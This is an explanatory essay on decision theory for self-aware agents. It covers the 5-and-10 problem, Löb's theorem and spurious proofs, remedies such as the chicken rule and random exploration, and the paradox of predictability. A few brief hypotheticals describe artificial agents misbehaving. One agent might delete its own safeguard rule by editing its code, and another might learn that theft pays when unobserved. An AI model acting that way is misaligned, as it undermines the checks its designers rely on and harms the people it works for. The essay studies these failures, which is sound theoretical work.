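According to Joyce, an agent has made up her mind when she is certain what she will do. But in the Death in Damascus case, the man's deliberation ends with him giving each option a probability of 0.5, which is as uncertain as he can be, so by Joyce's definition he finishes deliberating without making up his mind.

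Arntzenius accepts this and proposes that the final credences *are* the decision. His theory then evaluates a person's beliefs about her actions rather than the actions themselves, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach. Another problem is that a credence of 0.5 that he will go to Aleppo doesn't settle whether the man goes. Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether the end point is a real state of indecision, which some chancy mechanism then resolves, or just a set of credences. If it is just a set of credences, the theory doesn't explain how the man gets from them to an action.

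Joyce and Armendt have an easier answer: the man just picks a city, as a shopper picks one of several identical tins of soup. The shopper still takes the tin intentionally, but has no reason to swap it once it is in the basket. When the man picks Aleppo, he becomes confident that Death is there, and he has a whole night's ride in which to turn round. If he keeps updating his beliefs and acting on them, he will turn back, and then turn again. So he can carry out his choice only if he stops reconsidering it, even though he knows that by his own beliefs the other city now looks better. Armendt and Joyce accept that he will have grounds for regret whatever he does, but deny that this makes his choice irrational.

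## How an agent that can prove facts about itself may choose the worse option

The man in Damascus was never certain that he would avoid either city, so he could always work out the value of going to each. A program that can read its own code may become certain, before it acts, that it will not take a particular action. It then has to assign a value to that action, and the obvious methods either assign no value or allow any value. As a result, some programs take a $5 note over a $10 note without making a logical error.

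### Valuing the note that stays on the table

Suppose a program faces Ruth's choice between the five and the ten. It knows its own source code and, as standard probability theory requires, gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. That includes its own action, which follows from its code. If it is going to take the five, its probability of taking the ten is 0, and its probability of getting $10, given that it takes the ten, is 0/0. Ruth would have the same problem if she were certain that she wouldn't take one of the notes. She could avoid it by being only 97 per cent sure of her choice, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the program can't, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its code must also know its action.

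The program might use statements of the form "if I take the ten, I get so much" instead of conditional probabilities. In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This is the material conditional:

| The program takes the ten | It gets $0 | "If it takes the ten, it gets $0" |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

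A program that takes the five is in one of the last two rows, so the statement is true. But "if it takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason, as it would be with any other amount. A program that proves the statement with a low amount has therefore proved something true that doesn't help it choose between the notes.

People usually mean something else by "if" when they think about what they might have done. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account, "if Ruth had taken the five, she would have $5" is true when she has $5 in the possible worlds most like ours in which she takes the five. In those worlds she chooses differently, but the notes are the same. So Ruth can say what the five would have been worth to her even if she is certain she won't take it.

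This account is hard to extend to the program. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so there is no possible world in which the same program returns something else, just as there is none in which seven is even. Lewis counts every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause as true, which brings back the problem with the material conditional. We could instead look for the nearest world in which the *computer* picks up the ten despite its program, but in that world the hardware has failed. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such agents sometimes have to reason about "counterlogicals", meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Most accounts of counterfactuals do not cover these.

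### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a program A for the agent and a program U for its world. U returns the amount of money the agent ends up with.

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5
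    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's through quining, a standard technique for writing a program that contains a description of itself. A searches for a proof that the five is worth more than the ten, and if the search is long enough, A always returns 5. We would expect it to find no such proof and return 10, because the five is not worth more.

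### Löb's theorem

The explanation depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, and to stronger systems. If such a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising, because it seems that a good system should be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any P. Critch (2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Suppose the hypothesis is false. We may still want to say that if arithmetic proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if arithmetic could prove that statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is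 false. So a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P.

Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents that act on proofs about themselves, because acting on a proof can make its conclusion true. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, describes an agent that can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or kill itself, which is worth −100. Its rule is to drink the coffee unless it can prove that it will kill itself, in which case it kills itself. A proof that it will kill itself would therefore be correct. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent kills itself. The rule is obviously bad, since a proof that an agent will do something is no reason for the agent to do it. Program A follows a similar rule, although this is harder to see from its code.

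### Why the program takes five dollars

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A's search will find this proof, or another in which x is greater than y. In either case A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is also true.
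5. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs by elementary reasoning, which arithmetic can reproduce. Arithmetic therefore proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

Step 2 needs some care, because A stops searching eventually and the proof might be too long for it to find. Critch closes this gap with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the system can prove, for every limit k, that a proof of P within the limit would make P true. Then, as long as the limit grows fast enough with k, the system can prove P for every k above some threshold. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reaches a bounded version from a weaker assumption about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. It allows the length of a check to grow as a polynomial in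 the length of the proof, whereas Critch's assumptions require it to grow only in proportion. So the failure does not require unlimited computing power. (Both works use the theorem for a happier purpose, to show that two programs can cooperate because each proves that the other will.)

Everything A has proved is true: it gets $5 if it takes the $5, and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" holds because A does not return 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a misleadingly low valuation of an action, supported only by the fact that the agent does not take it. More thought won't correct the valuation, because it only confirms that A takes the $5, and neither will experience, because A never takes the $10 and so never finds out what happens when it does.

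The program works out what an action is worth while keeping the premise that it will not perform that action, which is the mistake that the middle reading of dadadarren's ban rules out. Ruth can drop the premise when she thinks about the other note, but A's code has no step for dropping it.

### The order in which the agent finds proofs

A LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects to step 2 because the agent acts on the proofs it finds, and it may find a different proof before it finds one of P. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two notes, whichever note it favours. Even if P is provable, the agent might first find a proof that the ten pays more, and take the ten. To complete step 2, it would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier in its search, and the poster argues that it can't. If the agent instead searches only for a proof of P, step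 2 holds, but the agent can never take more than $5.

The objection succeeds for the even-handed agent, which stops at a proof in favour of either note, but it fails for A. A ignores every proof that favours the ten, so no such proof can stop it from finding one that favours the five. A also accepts any proof in which x is greater than y, rather than looking for just one arbitrary sentence, and it returns 10 if its time runs out.

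The poster is right, however, that A treats the two options differently. Demski and Garrabrant say they "slightly cheated". A takes the five because it returns the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. If it treated the options alike, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

A lopsided design may still be natural. Fallenstein points out in a 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, that realistic agents will rarely be able to prove that an action is the best one. A more practical agent might take a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better. This cautious-sounding agent is vulnerable in the same way as A if its fallback is the ten.

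An agent that only wants a good enough result avoids the problem. Suppose it wants at least $7 and takes a note only after proving that doing so will get it at least $7. Any proof it acts on is about the note it actually takes, so the "if" clause is true and the proof can't be spurious. But such an agent doesn't compare its options, so with a target of $4 it could settle for the $5 note.

Even-handed agents aren't always safe either. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that know the order in which they look for proofs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which was designed for worlds that may depend on the logical fact of what an agent decides.) The agent has an imaginary device for checking whether any given sentence is provable. For each note, it tries the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this note,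 I get this amount". It then takes the note with the higher recorded amount.

Benson-Tilsen proves that this agent's choice depends only on what the options really pay and on the first amount it tries for each. If the possible amounts are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, it takes the five when, and only when, it tries 0 first for the ten and a higher amount first for the five. In that case, a proof that it will not take the ten would lead it to record 0 for the ten and at least 5 for the five, and so to take the five. Because the proof would make its own conclusion true, Löb's theorem implies that it exists. So the objection about search order applies to an even-handed agent that does not know its own search, but not always to one that does.

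### Short proofs

An even-handed agent could try short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant concede that it would then take the ten in their example, because it is very easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But they worry that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they do not get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The other program searches for a proof that the *worse* action is best. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, because the agent would act on it and thereby make its conclusion true. The agent can therefore choose the worse option even if it receives only valid proofs.

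Slepnev then adds a long calculation that the world has to complete before it pays the $10. A genuine proof that the better action pays $10 has to trace the whole calculation. The spurious proof doesn't need to include it, because it only has to show that the agent never takes that action. In a complicated enough world, an agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason.

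Proof length also fails as a general test of which counterfactuals are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so pays $10. Otherwise it takes action 2, which pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Mathematicians are generally confident it is consistent, so intuitively the agent would get $10 by taking action 1.

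But a fairly short proof shows that action 1 pays nothing. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then arithmetic has proved that action 1 pays $10. Arithmetic also proves that the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the payment is $10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so arithmetic is inconsistent and the payment is $0. If arithmetic is in fact consistent, the intuitive answer, that action 1 pays $10, has no proof, so preferring short proofs would not help.

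### Doubt about the hardware

No physical computer is perfectly reliable, so an agent that knows its program might keep a small credence that it will do something other than what the program dictates. This is enough to avoid dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it often doesn't solve the problem. First, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the two notes as described can still go through the spurious proof on the assumption that it does. Second, the value an agent assigns to an action can be well defined without being reasonable. In their example, an agent almost always takes the path on the left. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left because it associates going right with those consequences, something has gone wrong.

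The same can happen with the notes. Suppose the agent is sure that it will take the five unless a cosmic ray damages it, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If it is damaged, it expects to lose $50 through later mistakes. It reasons that if it takes the ten, it must be damaged, so it values the ten at $10 − $50 = −$40 and the five at $5. It therefore takes the five, which confirms its belief that it would take the ten only if damaged.

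*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a similar agent, which would pay a significant sum to have itself reset if it learned that it had taken the best action. The paper concludes that the basic problem lies in conditional probability itself, rather than in 0/0. A conditional probability reflects whatever might *cause* the agent to take the action, and this may have nothing to do with what the action would achieve. If the ten was forged, as Ruth inferred from a surprising forecast, it was forged whichever note she took. But if the agent took the ten because it wanted more money, there would be no damage.

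This also limits what option-credences can do. Ruth can use them to assign a value to the five, but whether that value is reliable depends on why she thinks she might take it.

### Exploring at random

An agent could instead try every action occasionally and learn from the results. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter for the small probability that the agent picks an action at random.

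*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why a learning agent might need it. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the ten will pay badly if the agent takes it. These bets lower the ten's apparent value, so the agent takes the five. The bets are then called off, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. The example is a deliberate worst case, and one commenter says an inductor modified to give probability 1 to anything already proved would handle it. But agents will also face problems in which they can't prove what their options pay.

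If the agent sometimes takes the ten at random, the trader loses those bets, and the agent learns to take the ten nearly every time. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

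Random exploration can be dangerous. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking a disastrous action in each decision, it has about a 63 per cent chance of taking that action at least once in 100 decisions.

The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine it applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. A theft from random exploration may go well, because the interviewer can't predict it or regards it as a one-off. But if stealing were the agent's normal policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. Exploration therefore doesn't show the agent what would happen if it adopted stealing as a policy. Similar failures occur whenever other agents predict what it will do.

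### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov proposed a direct remedy for the spurious proof. Before the agent evaluates its actions, it searches for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This is known as playing chicken with the universe.

If the agent's proof system never proves anything false, the agent never has to carry out its threat to take the ten if it proves that it won't. Such a proof would lead the agent to take the ten, which would make the proof false. The proof therefore doesn't exist, and the agent can't use it to show that the ten pays nothing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, one reader asked whether this means that the agent never makes a decision. The agent still decides, because the rule only prevents it from proving in advance what it will do.

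In Benson-Tilsen's model, an agent can get the same protection by always trying the highest possible amount first. It starts by looking for a note that it can prove pays $10. If it could prove that taking the five pays $10, it would take the five and get $5, so the statement it proved would be false. It can prove that taking the ten pays $10, so it takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen shows that this is the only search order that guarantees the best choice in every problem of this type. Commenters on Garrabrant's post point out that some later designs omit the explicit rule. At least one of these tries the best outcomes first, which has much the same effect.

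Benson-Tilsen worries that an agent following this rule is deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could take any action to which it gives probability 0, but in one framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

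Another objection concerns facts correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always pictures the number on a note just before it takes that note, and never at any other time. From scans of its brain, it might prove that it will picture a 5 and not a 10, without first proving anything about which note it will take. But if it took the ten, it would picture a 10. Assuming that it takes the ten therefore leads to a contradiction, from which the agent can derive any value for the ten. Nesov's rule doesn't seem to apply, because the agent has proved something only about its mental images.

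This objection works only if the agent's search for proofs about its own action is too short. Once the agent can prove that taking the ten leads to a contradiction, it needs one more step to prove that it won't take the ten. A long enough search would find that proof, and under the rule the agent would then take the ten. So the agent has to search at least slightly further when it applies the rule than when it works out the value of each action.

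A related problem is harder to avoid. The rule stops the agent from proving that it won't take the ten, but doesn't give the agent a way to work out what would happen if it did. Suppose the ten is worthless whenever there is a proof that the agent won't take it. There is no such proof, so the ten is worth $10. But some agents that follow the rule can prove that they would take the ten only if the rule had been triggered, and hence only if the ten were worthless, so they take the five. They judge the ten by a case in which the rule has been triggered, much as the earlier agent judged it by a case in which its circuits were damaged.

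### Changing the logic

We could also try to prevent the derivation by giving the agent a logic in which Löb's theorem does not hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referential sentences and three standard principles. Applied to knowledge, these are roughly that an agent knows whatever follows by simple inference from what it knows, that when it knows something it also knows that it knows it, and that it knows everything provable in its logic. Many common models of knowledge and belief include all three principles and become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency and are still plausible accounts of human-like knowledge and belief.

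Such a logic could stop an agent from moving from step 5 to step 6, but it would not by itself determine what the untaken note is worth. If the agent still uses the material conditional and concludes in some other way that it won't take the ten, it can again assign that note any value.

### Severing the action from its causes

Causal decision theory ignores the agent's beliefs about why it might take an action. In a version based on Judea Pearl's work, the agent represents the world as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate taking the ten, it removes every arrow leading into the point that represents its action, sets that point to "take the ten", and follows the remaining arrows forward. Cosmic rays no longer affect the result, because they could do so only through the arrows it removed. The agent therefore values the ten at $10 and the five at $5.

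This solves the problem of the two notes, but Soares and Fallenstein find it hard to say in general where to cut. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors and electric currents, but no single item called "the agent's action". The boundary is even less clear if the agent runs on several machines. They also imagine an agent that may overheat and whose actions take different amounts of computation. If its diagram treats the action as a single point with no history, the diagram may leave out the heat produced in choosing that action. They think a better diagram could probably include such effects, but how to draw one isn't obvious.

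*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests a similar separation for programs. The agent numbers its decisions. For each action, it considers a copy of itself that differs only in taking that action as soon as it reaches the current decision. It then tries to prove which copy would do best. The copy that takes the ten really does take it, so no proof about that copy can exploit a false "if" clause. One commenter thought this worked by restoring a clean separation between the decision process and everything else. That seems right, and the separation does no harm when the choice is between two banknotes.

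Changing the agent's action while leaving everything else as it was can do harm when something else in the world runs the same program or predicts its output. A twin that must do the same as the agent will then appear to act independently. Benson-Tilsen mentions reasoning about what other agents would achieve in the same position, but sets this option aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

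### Learning what the options pay

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid assigning any payoff to an action the agent does not take. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each one, it considers hypotheses, each pairing a recommended option with a promised reward between 0 and 1. It chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then learns the actual reward.

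The theory requires that the agent's estimates not be higher, on average in the long run, than the rewards it receives. If a hypothesis repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if these tests show that its predictions are too high.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between the two notes, with the ten worth 1 and the five worth 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's own estimate must be at least 1. Since its estimates can't stay above its actual rewards, it must receive 1 on average in the long run, so it takes the ten in all but a vanishing share of cases. A spurious belief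 that the ten is worthless can't last, because the agent needs results from actual tests to reject the hypothesis that recommends the ten.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which it is a mistake to ask what reward an untaken option would have given. The safe option always gives 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. So the other option seems to be worth 1 whenever the agent takes the safe one, but gives 0 whenever the agent actually takes it. An agent that knew the value of both options perfectly and always took the better one would contradict itself. The learning agent judges options by the rewards they give when it takes them, and comes to choose the safe option nearly every time.

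The agent does not have to test hypotheses at random. In one construction, the hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the amount it promised and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Someone who can read the program may then be able to foresee its tests, which reduces the security-guard problem. If the interviewer can tell when the agent will try stealing, the agent will learn that stealing loses it the job.

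The main weakness is that the guarantee applies only in the long run. The agent can take the five many times before it learns better, and the theory does not determine what it should do in a choice it will face only once. The agent also has to try options that look promising to find out whether they are bad, and a bad one could be fatal. And it needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it considers, so it can't cover every strategy that it could carry out.

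### Easy from outside

The right answer is still easy for us to see. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this may be because we look at the problem from outside. We describe a world with a place for an agent and ask which agent would do best there. This already separates the agent from its world and makes the payoff depend on what the agent does, which they regard as most of what solving the problem requires. An agent inside the world can't observe this dependence, because it sees only the result of the action it takes.

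They don't think it follows that counterfactuals are merely something agents invent, since people somehow choose well. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would mean, for example that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still sees that taking the five would be worse. The program can have an equally absurd idea about taking the ten, but it takes the five, and the absurd idea stops it from seeing its mistake.

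## Why a predictor inside the world can fail against a system that hears the prediction

In the earlier examples, Ruth's computer gave her a forecast whenever she wanted one, and the programs that chose between the two notes could prove facts about their own code. But some systems will make any forecast they receive about themselves false, however much the forecaster knows. If Ruth were such a system, nobody could give her an accurate forecast of her choice, so she could not deliberate with one in front of her.

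### A box with two lights

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. This is a counterpredictive device, a system that receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. A one-line program can do the same by returning 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

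The box is puzzling because it can be deterministic. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate everything that followed. In a deterministic world, such an intellect would foresee the whole future. Suppose it is part of the world and has to enter its prediction into the box. It seems bound to be right, because it can calculate what the box will do, but also bound to be wrong, because a working box makes any prediction entered into it false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

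Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to a few equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A. The device ensures that A = not-P. Together these require that

P = not-P,

which has no solution. In other words, the device has no fixed point. The predictor can't get round this by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the device reacts to whatever the predictor finally enters.

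Nothing contradictory happens in the world, however. If the predictor enters 0 whenever it can't find a solution, it will enter 0 and the device will return 1. Everyone, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. The predictor knows the device will return 1, but if it entered 1, the device would return 0.

### Forecasts of a decision

Donald MacKay, a physicist who later worked on the brain, raised a similar problem about human decisions in 1960. He assumed for the sake of argument that a brain is as mechanical as a clock, and that an observer can calculate from its state what the person will choose. If the person hears the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the observer used. The observer could allow for this and calculate what she will do if she believes the forecast. But such a forecast may be correct only if she does believe it, so she would not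 be mistaken to reject it. MacKay called the choice logically indeterminate, meaning that before she makes it, there is no forecast of it that she would be mistaken to reject.

MacKay's argument works for a complete description of Ruth's brain, which has to include what she believes about the description, but it works less well for a single choice. If Ruth believes she will take the ten, her brain changes slightly, but she takes the ten whether she believes it or not. MacKay hoped the argument would reconcile free choice with determinism, but Rummens and Cuypers think his critics had convincingly refuted him by the early 1970s.

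Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to prove something stronger. A forecast can influence people even if nobody announces it. For example, an insurance agent who turns down a reckless driver reveals his forecast, and the driver may then take more care. Scriven then considers a person who gets no hint but can work out the forecast for herself. He calls her "contrapredictive" if she cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about any difference between her options.

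Ruth can take $5 or $10. Suppose proving her computer wrong is worth s dollars to her. If it forecasts that she will take the ten, taking the ten is worth 10 to her and taking the five is worth 5 + s. If it forecasts the five, taking the five is worth 5 and taking the ten is worth 10 + s.

| Value of proving the computer wrong | If it forecasts the ten | If it forecasts the five |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | She takes the ten | She takes the ten |
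| $3 | She takes the ten | She takes the ten |
| $6 | She takes the five | She takes the ten |

So a taste for rebellion makes no difference unless s is above 5, in which case every forecast she hears turns out to be false.

Suppose that Ruth is contrapredictive in this sense, has all the information the forecaster has, and can calculate anything that follows from it before she chooses. Scriven argues that the information can't imply that she will take the ten. If it did, she would work this out and take the five, so the information would have implied something false. The same goes for the five. So if the information is true, it implies neither choice. Scriven points out that a secret forecast would still be a forecast, but here the forecaster can't derive one from the information, even in secret.

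Scriven uses an experiment on himself to argue that a person need not do what is predicted, even by someone who knows everything about him. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand. This is good evidence that he can defy an announced prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone can always work out an unannounced one in time to defy it.

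Scriven adds that a person can defeat statistical forecasts too. If the forecaster expects him to do something 70 per cent of the time, he can do it 30 per cent of the time. But this rule fails at 50 per cent, where he would do what the forecaster expected. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a character called Bob, whose rule avoids this problem. When someone tells Bob the probability that he will do something, he does it if the figure is below 50 per cent and doesn't otherwise, so any figure they give him is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

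### Who finishes calculating first

Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof depends on a premise he did not state. The forecaster needs to do enough calculation to predict Ruth, and how much is enough depends on how much Ruth does. Ruth needs to do enough to duplicate the forecaster's work. Scriven assumed that both can finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it.

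Suppose simulating a calculation always takes 10 per cent more steps than the calculation itself. If Ruth does 1,000 steps, the forecaster needs 1,100 to predict her. Ruth would need 1,210 steps to duplicate that, and the forecaster would then need 1,331. However many steps each can do, they can't both finish simulating each other. The one with too little computing power fails, and if that is Ruth, she can't find out which prediction she has to defy.

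For any given Ruth, there could be a forecaster powerful enough to predict her, and for any given forecaster, there could be a Ruth powerful enough to escape. Scriven needed a single Ruth who could escape every possible forecaster. He might give her unlimited time, so that she doesn't have to choose until she has found the forecast. But if the forecaster also has unlimited time, neither ever finishes.

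Rummens and Cuypers object that the paradox has nothing to do with speed. In their version, the predictor must commit to a prediction at a fixed time, early enough for the other system to hear it and react, so more computing power doesn't help. This is true, but Lewis and Richardson had already granted that someone can defy a forecast she hears. Speed matters only when she has to work out the forecast herself.

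### The sealed envelope

A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by hiding its real prediction from the device. Suppose it enters 0, knowing the device will then return 1. If it writes 1 on a slip of paper and seals the slip in an envelope, its written prediction is correct. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar point about a predictor that stores the right answer in its memory. The stored answer is a correct prediction and a physical part of the world, but the predictor can't reveal it without making it false.

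The paradox therefore shows only that a predictor inside the world can't tell the device what it will do, and leaves open whether the predictor can know this. In practice, the prediction may be hard to keep secret. A forecaster who acts on a forecast may give it away, as the insurance agent's case illustrates, and Rummens warns that even secret use of such knowledge can lead the other person to discover it.

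Sealed forecasts are of little use to someone who is deciding. Ruth's computer could print its forecast face down, and she could turn the paper over after taking a note. The forecast might be right every time, even on days when she would have defied it if she had read it first. But she can't take the forecast into account when she compares the notes unless she has already read it, and then she can also defy it.

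Scriven points out that a person can generally prove wrong at most one fewer forecaster than she has options. With two notes on the table, if one computer forecasts the ten and another the five, one of them will be right whichever she chooses.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing two kinds of predictability. A world has external predictability if an observer outside it could foresee everything that happens in it, and embedded predictability if some system inside it could. They hold that determinism guarantees external predictability but not embedded predictability.

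They argue that an embedded predictor must meet a condition that an external observer doesn't face. The laws and the initial state of the world determine both the prediction P and the action A. An external observer makes a separate prediction, P*, which is not an event in the world, and can set it equal to A. An embedded predictor has only P, whose value is already determined, so P = A is a further condition that the world may or may not satisfy. The world usually does satisfy it, at least approximately. For example, when astronomers predict where Jupiter will be, their calculations have a gravitational effect on the planet, but it is small enough to ignore.

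A forecaster inside the universe can also have this advantage. Someone standing beside the box who sees which colour a friend enters knows at once which light will flash, as long as the box doesn't react to the onlooker's own forecast. Fink says much the same about people in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. Someone who is still weighing her reasons does not yet know what she will decide, but an observer with perfect knowledge of her brain might. So a person's inability to predict her own choice doesn't make it unpredictable to everyone else.

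Ismael gives a different reason why no predictor inside the world could match Laplace's intellect. Such a predictor could never get all the information it needs. In Newton's physics, it could collect any number of facts and still not know whether it had them all, and one more object somewhere could change the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast one second before the box flashes. Something that happens 200,000 kilometres away at that moment could still affect the box in time, but no news of it could have reached the predictor before the forecast.

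In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that a predictor might collect a great many facts and correctly guess, by luck, that there are no others. It would then have all the correct information without knowing it, but its forecast would fail if someone entered it into the box. Dorst also imagines a small world made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, whose inhabitants might be able to survey all of it.

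Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in a 2016 book and later abandoned. On this view, the laws of nature are only the best summary of everything that happens, including the forecast and the box's reaction to it. They do not make things happen. Anyone who derives a false forecast from the true initial facts must therefore have had the wrong summary. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing by striking a note on the same piano, which changes the melody. The explanation requires that the future does not yet exist, which Dorst admits is hard to reconcile with some of our best physical theories.

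For a box on a table, neither explanation seems necessary. The onlooker knows no more about distant stars than the predictor does and still gets the answer right, so missing information about the universe can't be why the predictor fails. Ismael's other explanation, that the past affects which light flashes only through the forecast, is better. For Dorst's lucky guesser, a calculation covering the whole world would have to include the guesser and its coming forecast. The calculation might never finish, or it might show correctly that the guesser will enter the wrong colour. Neither result would mean that the guesser was wrong about the laws. Dorst mentions that Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin see no need to explain the impossibility further, and this seems right for the box.

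### Whether the paradox is about computation

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the paradox comes from undecidability, the fact that no program can answer every question of certain kinds. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, we could write a second program that runs the tester on its own code. The second program would then run forever if the tester predicted that it would stop, and stop if the tester predicted that it would run forever. The tester would be wrong either way, just like a predictor facing the box.

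Rummens accepts that Gijsbers has found an example of the paradox in which undecidability matters, but denies that undecidability explains every example. When the predictor enters 0 by default, everyone can work out what will happen. The same is true if it refuses to answer or picks an answer by some deterministic "random" method, as long as we know the method. Rummens's argument is stronger, because the box has only two possible inputs and we can list what it does with each, so its behavior is decidable.

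*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) goes much further, claiming that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism" and shows that no physical agent can predict its own future states. The paradox does refute scientific determinism if that means that something inside the world could predict everything. But it doesn't refute determinism itself, since the box can be completely deterministic. The claim about self-prediction is also too strong if it covers single actions. If someone will take the ten whatever she reads, a forecast that she will take it will be right even if she reads it.

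### How long it takes to simulate oneself

Self-prediction has another limit, which does not depend on defiance. Suppose a program decides what to do by first simulating its own run in full, and that the run takes N steps. The simulation has to cover all N steps, and the program then needs at least one more to act on the result. The run would therefore take at least N + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption, so such a program never reaches a decision. Ruth and the forecaster face the same timing problem, but here one program is both the predictor and the system being predicted.

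Ismael discusses a more general argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Because of the halting problem, a decision-maker has no general method for finding out whether she will reach a decision at all. And in general she can't learn what she will decide without doing something at least as complex as the deliberation. Lloyd offers this to explain why we think we are free.

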